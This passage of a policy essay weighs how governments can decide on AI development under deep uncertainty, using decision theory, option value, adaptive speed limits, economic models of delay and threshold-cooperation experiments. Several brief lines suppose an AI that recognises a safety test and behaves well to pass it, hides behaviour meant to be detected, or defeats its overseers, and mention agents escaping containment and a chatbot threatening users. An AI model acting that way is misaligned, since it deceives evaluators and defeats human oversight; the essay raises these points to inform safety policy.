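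Nordhaus finds the assumption of infinite harm unrealistic. A society that accepted it would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every option and don't affect the choice. He accepts that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal, but finds no case in the climate evidence where they make the calculation impossible. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formulation of them.

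Extinction can kill at most the eight billion people alive today, so someone who counts only them gets a large but finite loss, and Nordhaus is right that nobody has to accept an infinite one. Someone who also counts future generations has to estimate how many people they would include. That estimate could reasonably be thousands or billions of times larger than today's population, so Weitzman's warning about arbitrary caps applies to it in full.

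### Tiny chances of vast harm

Let *L* be the loss from going at full speed if the technology is dangerous. With the other payoffs unchanged, full speed is better than slow only if *p* is below 30/(*L* − 30). For a loss of 1,000, this threshold is 3.1%, as before. For a loss of a billion, it is three in 100 million. Since hardly anyone could show that a new technology is safer than that, a government that followed this rule would slow down almost every new technology.

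The same argument can also be made against halting. Someone could claim a one in 100 million chance that halting leaves humanity without the one technology that could have saved it. If the loss is large enough, even that small a chance would rule out halting. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that no one can estimate.

Officials often ignore risks below some probability threshold. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks expected less than once in 100,000 years, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). But officials could then ignore a catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance by splitting it into 10,000 scenarios, each with a one in ten million chance. Phillips-Robins therefore tells agencies not to dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

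The worry about tiny probabilities has limited force for superintelligence. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 discussion gave a median estimate of 0.12%, which is higher than many risks that people insure against. The worry does apply to arguments such as the claim that a small research grant is worthwhile because it might cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

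### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats more often apply the precautionary principle to unknown risks. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it is little help in choosing between slow and halt.

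The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would have people follow maximin, but only under four conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- they have no reliable information about the probabilities;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options they reject could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
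- the threats they consider are realistic.

Superintelligence meets the condition about probabilities as well as almost anything could. Many experts think the threat is realistic enough to take seriously, though sceptics would disagree. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about the 70 that slow development offers over halting, but it may matter more than almost anything else to a patient with an incurable disease. The condition about unacceptable outcomes rules out full speed, which could lead to −1,000, whereas many people could accept −60. But if a rival may proceed, halting could lead to −900, which is hardly acceptable either. Gardiner's principle therefore makes a stronger case against full speed than for a halt.

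The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because regulation, inaction and everything in between all carry some risk. But he makes an exception for catastrophes. Farber lists three versions that Sunstein has proposed for them. In the weakest, regulators should take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. In the second, they should pay for a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost. In the strictest, they should sometimes identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards against applying it foolishly. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" applies when a harm could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it, and under it regulators should choose the least costly means of protection.

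The version with a margin of safety fits the table best. A government that goes slowly instead of at full speed gives up only 30 if the technology is safe and avoids a loss of 940 if it is dangerous. Halting instead of going slowly gives up another 70 in the first case and avoids another 60 in the second, which is worthwhile only if danger is more likely than not.

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects a year of safety research to help, but for someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, the year would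 have to remove more than half of it. Delay also carries a security risk if a less careful state builds superintelligence first. These harms count against forms of precaution that ignore them, but Sunstein's versions already account for the downsides of protective measures.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats. They warn that waiting for proof may be fatal, quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They would also shift the burden of proof to developers, who know most about their own systems, and keep products off the market until developers fully understand the possible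 harm.

The law is not settled enough to support this conclusion. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both rulings and accept that reversing the burden still lacks sufficient international support. They also describe a weaker reading, under which precaution permits states to restrict a technology but does not require them to. This reading has better support and would help a government defend limits on AI against a complaint under trade law. But requiring developers to fully understand a superintelligence before selling it would amount to a halt, which the Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective measures" does not clearly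 cover.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to find policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures, even if they are best in none. As Farber describes it, analysts run each candidate policy through a computer model under hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of different assumptions. They search the results for conditions that make the most promising policies fail, redesign the policies to handle those conditions, and run the model again.

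The invented table is small enough to do this by hand. Let the chance of danger be 1%, 10% or 60% if no rival proceeds, and let the chance that a rival proceeds be zero or 50%. That makes six futures, with these expected payoffs:

| Chance of danger | Chance of a rival | Full speed | Slow | Halt | Slow, with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 89 | 69 | 0 | 64 |
| 10% | 0 | −10 | 57 | 0 | 52 |
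| 60% | 0 | −560 | −8 | 0 | −13 |
| 1% | 50% | −106 | −166 | −450 | −131 |
| 10% | 50% | −155 | −172 | −450 | −137 |
| 60% | 50% | −430 | −204 | −450 | −169 |

Suppose the government will accept any policy whose payoff is within 50 of the best of the original three. Halt fails this test in five futures and full speed fails in three. Slow fails in only one, where the technology is probably safe and a rival may well proceed. The analysts therefore redesign slow so that the government watches the rival and lets developers speed up if the rival proceeds. Watching lowers the payoff by 5 in every case, and the late start lowers it by another 20 if the rival proceeds, so the payoffs in the three states are 65, −65 and −325. The new policy's payoff is never more than about 25 below that of the best original policy.

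People had to agree on the payoffs, the six futures and the margin of 50, but not on which future was likely. The more futures with a rival they included, the better full speed would have looked. The trigger could also backfire, since two countries that each speed up when the other does may start a race.

### Adaptive plans and signposts

A policy with a trigger is a simple adaptive plan. Its designers choose indicators to monitor, called signposts, and decide in advance what they will do when one reaches a certain level. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. Planners track the sea level and other indicators, and bring forward or postpone major works, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, depending on what they find.

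Most AI rules lack the second half of such a plan. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All can change, but none specifies what information should lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail. Still, an official with no agreed signposts has to make the whole case for changing the rules again each time the evidence changes.

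Signposts also work better for flood defence than for AI. The sea rises by millimetres a year, which gives engineers decades to respond. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a government takes a year to act on a signpost, AI will by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long. An AI system may also hide the behaviour that the signpost is meant to detect.

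### Attempts to apply it to AI

Analysts have used these methods for military planning, bank supervision and Dutch flood defences, but hardly at all for AI. In a forum post, Max, a specialist in AI governance, proposed modelling governments, companies and users as interacting agents and testing policies on thousands of simulated futures. He called his outline of the model very rough and preliminary.

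In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot study of what governments should prepare for. They avoided planning for the most likely case, and Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows why. An influenza pandemic had topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government had not prepared for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms.

They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each kind by combining opposites such as intended and unintended harm. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed model. For each one, they asked whether a scenario called for it, whether a government could do it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might cause. Finally, they ranked the capabilities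 under five decision rules, which ranged from counting anything useful and not too harmful to insuring only against the worst cases.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that held in a full study, a government could start preparing before it had decided how cautious to be. But four of the five rules count any capability that helps at least moderately, so their similar rankings are not very surprising. Under the fifth, which counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions scored almost nothing and containing deployed models ranked first.

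The study is a demonstration, as Mengesha and colleagues say. Their own team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They had no computer model of how a crisis would unfold, so they could not look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They also left out triggers. In their most worrying result, which is provisional, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 might be little better off than one with none.

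### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 against basing policy on probabilities of extinction, and offered an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control by fairly ordinary means. Their main approach to catastrophic risk would be resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its cause. This would include better cyber defences, pandemic preparation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

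Strengthening hospitals and computer networks is a robust policy because it helps whether the next attack comes from an AI system, a criminal or a hostile state. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this claim, since the company contained it without knowing who was responsible.

The claim holds only for failures that people can recover from. Suppose that resilience costs 5, can be combined with either full speed or slow, and removes 80% of the loss from a recoverable failure but none of the loss from an unrecoverable one. Without resilience, full speed beats slow up to a 3.1% chance of danger. With resilience, that threshold rises to 13.8% if every failure is recoverable, but stays at 3.1% if none is. A government that chose full speed because it trusted its resilience would be betting heavily that failures would be recoverable.

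Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an unrecoverable takeover is very unlikely, because people will not hand enough power to systems that have not earned their trust. They may be right, but the people who fear superintelligence reject this prediction. Adding resilience to other policies is robust under both views, but using it as a reason not to slow down is robust only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Resilience also requires people who can carry out the recovery, and there might be none after a gradual disempowerment.

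## Whether to act now or wait for evidence

A government that distrusts today's estimates can put off part of its decision and hope to know more later. Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives while the government can still act on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses, jobs and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

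Leaded petrol followed this pattern. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, despite objections from doctors who could not show that the small amounts in street air did harm. Researchers had good evidence of harm to children by the 1970s, but most cars then ran on leaded petrol, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

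Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma," between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society.

Waiting may bring less useful knowledge about AI than Collingridge's dilemma assumes, because the systems studied may already be out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew in one year from those taking a human under 10 minutes to those taking about half an hour. The kind of system in use would change during a two-year study of how people use AI. Late control may also be impossible for superintelligence, whereas for petrol it was only expensive.

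Developers have sometimes acted without proof of danger. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary calculations leave out a loss that comes with an irreversible choice. Someone who builds on a wilderness can no longer preserve it if she later learns that it was worth more than the buildings. If she considers only its expected value, she will build too often. The value of keeping the choice open until she knows more is called option value.

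As in the earlier example, building a new technology at full speed has a payoff of 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, and waiting shrinks any later gain or loss by 10%.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 90 | −900 | 40.5 |

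Waiting is worthwhile only if it provides new information. The option value is 45, the difference between the last two rows, and it comes entirely from not building the technology if it proves dangerous.

A test need not be perfect to make waiting worthwhile. If a year's research produced one that caught 80% of dangerous technologies and never flagged a safe one, waiting would be worth 76.5. If the test also flagged a fifth of safe technologies, waiting would still be worth 59.4. But a dangerous AI system that recognised the test and behaved well would pass it, and if a government relied on the result, the value of waiting would fall back to near 40.5.

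The choice still depends on the probability of danger. Building now is better than waiting if that probability is below about 1%, even if waiting would certainly reveal the truth. Never building is better than building on present knowledge if the probability is above 9.1%. If Irving is right that the main debates about AI safety will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, a government will have to choose based on roughly what it knows today. With these payoffs, it would build at a 5% risk but not at the 50% Irving estimates.

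Option value also matters when developers choose how to release a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one that users can download and run themselves. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it after bad news. Even if both releases look equally risky today, the ability to withdraw is an advantage that isn't counted in today's risk estimate. However, delay can also cause deaths, which are irreversible too.

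### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by waiting, which means keeping it at its present scale while its side effects emerge, or by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens. The July attack on Hugging Face was an example of learning by doing, because no test of a single agent could have shown 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

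Learning by doing works best when small trials give warning of large dangers. Suppose the government in the table first allows a tenth of the technology, then decides a year later whether to allow the rest. If harm is proportional to scale, the trial gains 10 or loses 100 and reveals which kind of technology it is. The plan is worth about 81, nearly as much as learning the truth without any trial. If the danger appears only at full scale, the trial gains 10 whether or not the technology is dangerous, and the government goes on to allow the rest. The plan is then worth about 42, slightly less than allowing everything at once.

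*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can respond. This is a good argument for harms that people can detect and correct, such as bad medical advice, but it fails for an AI takeover, because people would learn of the danger too late to respond.

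### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm when both kinds of learning are possible. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Each period, the firm chooses how far to scale it up and can never scale back down. Scaling up helps society if the technology is good and harms society if it is bad. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

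For example, a firm and society might each gain 100 if a technology is safe, but if it is dangerous, society would lose 1,000 and the firm would bear only 200 of that. The firm would then build at any risk below 33%, while society would want it to build only if the risk is below 9.1%.

The regulator could use taxes, fixed limits or more complicated schemes. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology if she controlled it, given the evidence so far, and caps the firm at that level. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. The cap rises after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

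They prove that society does at least as well under this rule as if the regulator ran the technology herself, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it likes, within the assumptions. Suppose private evidence raises the firm's estimate of the danger to 40%, so it stops short of the cap. If a firm that bears only a fifth of the loss would rather stop, society would too. So when the firm holds back because of what it knows, society doesn't lose and may gain. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then she can't do better than choosing the level herself.

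The rule also needs no binding commitment. If a government bans a technology for ten years and researchers show after three that it is safe, officials will want to lift the ban, and firms will plan on it. Under an adaptive limit, the cap at each date is the one the regulator would choose then anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that provides the full guarantee and that the regulator would never want to revise. But they assume the regulator always wants what is best for society. Officials who face lobbying or an election might still raise the cap too soon.

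### What the speed limit takes for granted

The guarantee covers the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but it assumes that she and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is bad. She needs that probability to calculate the cap. Two ministries that start at 0.1% and 10% would calculate different caps, and the theorem provides no way to tell which is right. So the speed limit doesn't remove deep uncertainty, although it gives the ministries a common way to respond to new evidence.

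The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's level and stop it from rising. Officials could measure the computing power used to train a model, but Bengio and colleagues report that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after the initial training, which a cap on this computing power would miss. A cap on public release would not have stopped the July attack, which happened during internal tests.

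The most doubtful assumption for superintelligence is that a bad technology does some harm at every level, and more as it grows. AI could be useful for years and become catastrophic only once it can defeat its overseers, so a trial before that point would not reveal the danger. A regulator who took each useful year as evidence of safety would raise the cap just when she should lower it. She could account for this when calculating the cap, but she would need some idea of where the threshold was.

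Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. They published this version of their paper in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The lack of significant harm is also weak evidence about whether a pause would have been wise, since a reckless decision with a 5% chance of disaster turns out well 95% of the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

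### Three models of delay

Other economic models give different reasons for delay. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) favors delay because it gives society time to learn about the risk. In its model, a new technology raises growth in every sector of the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. If that chance is initially 5%, and the disaster would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, the chance falls to about 0.7% after 20 years without one. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting where the harm would be smallest, and then to speed up.

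They also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. More capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If people discount the future at 5% a year, the first five years contain 14% of the total present value of the benefits when benefits grow at 2% a year, but only 5% when they grow at 4%.

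In this model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The simplification doesn't fit the risk of takeover by a superintelligence, because 20 years without a disaster would be little evidence of safety if nobody had built one. Their fallback policy, which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, also suits misuse better than it suits a system that can break out of the sector it was meant for.

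*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) leaves out learning. In its model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it before stopping for good. Society should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the risk. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so the ratio is 10, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

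Restraint in Jones's model therefore depends on how much more people want once they are rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) goes further, finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion might refuse to develop transformative AI at all if she could not eliminate the extinction risk. The result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But few people would accept a 96% chance that everyone dies now for a 4% chance of 1,400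 more years, even though the average, 56 years, is higher than 40. Bostrom's later models allow for this by giving extra years less weight.

Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence is worthwhile only if people use the time to make it safer. He usually favours launching as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, and mostly finds that the best delay is less than ten years when the risk is higher. He also favours an early launch if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

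Bostrom's simplest assumptions exaggerate the harm of waiting. They include a constant death rate that leaves people an average of 40 more years, which works out to 2.5% a year. At that rate, a five-year delay that halved the risk from 20% to 10% would slightly lower life expectancy, from 1,120 years to 1,117. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At the actual rate, the same delay would raise life expectancy to more than 1,200 years.

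The three models have different implications for a five-year pause. If researchers made no progress on safety, Bostrom would reject it, because people would die during the delay without any benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman could support it if people learned more about the danger during those years. In Jones's model, it would postpone growth and leave the yearly risk unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that developers gain safety knowledge by using computing power, so how much they learned during a pause would depend on how much of that power went to safety research.

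Counting future generations would matter more than any of these differences. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, with future generations counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. According to a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the analysis omits other important considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

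For many cases, Bostrom prefers moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could study the system they were worried about instead of a weaker one. But the developer would have to contain that system the whole time, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July.

### How demands for proof delayed action

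A company that profits from a technology has a reason to ask for more evidence, no matter what the existing evidence shows. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that companies can use such requests to prevent regulation.

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion in 1964. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets but did not give the Food and Drug Administration general authority over tobacco until 2009. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific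 proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The dispute over fossil fuels followed a similar course. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print his words beside the cancer doctor's and a passage from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. They blank out the subject of each passage and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

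The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the letter. Tobacco companies asked for proof when a great deal of it existed, whereas nobody has direct evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and a person can sincerely find the indirect evidence weak. The more troubling difference is that smokers' deaths eventually settled whether smoking kills, and survivors could act on the answer. An official who demands the same kind of proof for an AI takeover could get it only after the takeover, when it would be too late to act.

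Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure, and many have worked for technology companies or received funding from them.

### Rules that produce evidence

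Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps to remove that ignorance.

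Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessment, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage empty paperwork. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues surveyed fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts make that comparison.

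A legal duty to record dangers matters because, without one, companies have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone sue the company. If every developer must record the dangers it finds, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage for looking for them.

The option-value example roughly shows what such rules are worth. When the government waits, each percentage point added to the chance of detecting a dangerous technology raises the value of waiting by 0.45. A reporting rule that costs 1 is therefore worth adopting if it raises that chance by a little over two points. This assumes that someone will halt the project if the reports are bad. If officials would go ahead regardless, the evidence has no value for the decision, and collecting it only causes delay.

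Process rules also produce evidence mainly about existing systems, not about much more capable ones. Some developers object that the rules would be burdensome or lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people to adopt them.

### When early rules last too long

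Early rules can also preserve mistakes. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Researchers later learned that some substances cause cancer in rats by a process that does not occur in humans, but the clause makes no exception for them. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 under a matching rule for colourings, although it said the dye's effect in rats does not occur in people. A law that defined dangerous AI by the computing power used to train it could become outdated much sooner.

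Uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful work before any rule takes effect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, but others would have helped patients.

Rules can also protect large companies, because small ones can less easily afford to comply. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those services became 17% more concentrated. This is less of a concern with a duty to register the most advanced AI systems. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so any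 company that can build one can afford to register it. Casper and colleagues similarly defend using thresholds of cost or computing power to decide when such duties apply, because the worst result of a badly chosen threshold is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. A licence that only today's leading companies could obtain would be a much greater barrier.

A temporary halt could become permanent too, if the officials and companies that benefit from it resist lifting it. In the worked example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 85.5 if the government always builds a technology that proves safe. If it might never do so, waiting is still better than building now as long as the chance of that is below 47%. This limit falls if the government learns less from the delay. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by making a halt expire unless they renew it, although the industry would then know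 when to lobby.

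## Agreement among rivals who do not know where the danger lies

A halt in one country does not stop developers in another. Rivals might all be willing to stop short of a catastrophe, but they would have to agree on where to stop, and nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate negotiations, where countries want to avoid a tipping point but don't know how much warming would trigger it.

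### Ten players and a threshold

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg turned the climate problem into a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) and *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Across the two papers, 500 students each played one of five versions in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. After practice rounds, each group played once for real money.

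Every player started with €11, enough to buy ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. The chips went into a joint project that paid each of the ten players five cents for every chip in it. But if the number of chips fell below a threshold, each player lost €15, which came out of a separate €20 fund if necessary. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though the pledges were not binding.

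In the simplest version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If each player bought 15, each made €12.50, and if nobody bought any, each lost €4. In the other versions, the players knew only a range. After they had bought their chips, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from that range, with every value equally likely.

| Threshold | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Result for the ten groups |
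|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | Eight avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it, the rest none |

With a known threshold, the players mainly have to coordinate. If the other nine buy 135 chips, the tenth can pay €6 for the last 15 and avoid losing €15. She has no reason to cheat as long as she trusts the others to do their part.

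When the threshold is uncertain, a player has to weigh what one more chip is worth to her against its cost. If the range is 145 to 155, each chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to her. An expensive chip costs her 95 cents after the five-cent return, so she buys it. If the range is 140 to 160, each chip cuts the chance by only five points. That is worth €7.50 to the group but only 75 cents to her, so she doesn't buy it. The other players reason the same way, and they all lose €15.

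In general, a player will keep buying only if the range is no wider than her loss divided by the net cost of a chip. In this game, that limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. As Barrett and Dannenberg predicted, groups did well when the range was ten chips wide and failed when it was 20. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised average purchases by about half, but no group reached safety. Better forecasts of a tipping point might therefore do little to prevent disaster until they become very precise.

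Uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered far less. The 2012 paper reports that players still cooperated when they did not know how much they would lose by missing a known threshold. This makes sense, because someone who is equally likely to lose €10 or €20 still expects to lose €15 on average and will pay €6 to prevent it. Rivals in AI may therefore not need to agree on whether a loss of control would kill everyone or merely ruin their countries, and would gain more from knowing how close they were to losing control.

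### How far the game applies to AI

In the AI version of this game, buying a chip means giving up some capability that a rival might keep. There is some hope, because a larger potential loss makes people willing to cooperate across a wider range of uncertainty. If the players had stood to lose €30, the limit on that range would have been 31.6 chips, enough in theory to cover every version of the game except the last. A government facing the death of its whole population should be willing to stop well short of the danger, even if it has only a rough idea of where the danger begins.

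But the students all knew there was a threshold and knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments of this kind gave players a known probability distribution. Rivals in AI have no such distribution. One may believe the threshold is close, while another doubts it exists or thinks its own engineers are careful enough to go further. The second rival has no reason to hold back, however large the loss would be.

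In other ways, cooperation was harder in the game than in real life. The students were anonymous and played only once, whereas a handful of governments and companies deal with one another for years and can punish those that cheat. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties, such as the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer, when fear of the threshold is not enough to secure cooperation. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

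Governments could also agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. Everyone would then know where to stop. But slightly exceeding an invented limit would probably do no immediate harm, so countries would need some other reason to respect it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rivals can cause a disaster even if none of them is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a risky step alone. If they all act on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one of them has to underestimate the danger.

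Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. To bring this down to 5%, each laboratory would have to cut its chance of error to about 0.5%.

This calculation assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be only 5%. If half of each laboratory's chance of error came from a shared mistake, the chance would be about 25%. AI companies do share methods and published research, so 40% is probably too high for ten companies with a 5% error rate each. But shared mistakes make a second opinion from another laboratory less useful.

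A vote would help if the errors were independent. The chance that at least six of the ten laboratories wrongly judge the model safe would then be about three in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still, but it would also block more safe models. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A wrongly blocked release is easier to accept when people can reconsider it later but can't undo a catastrophe.

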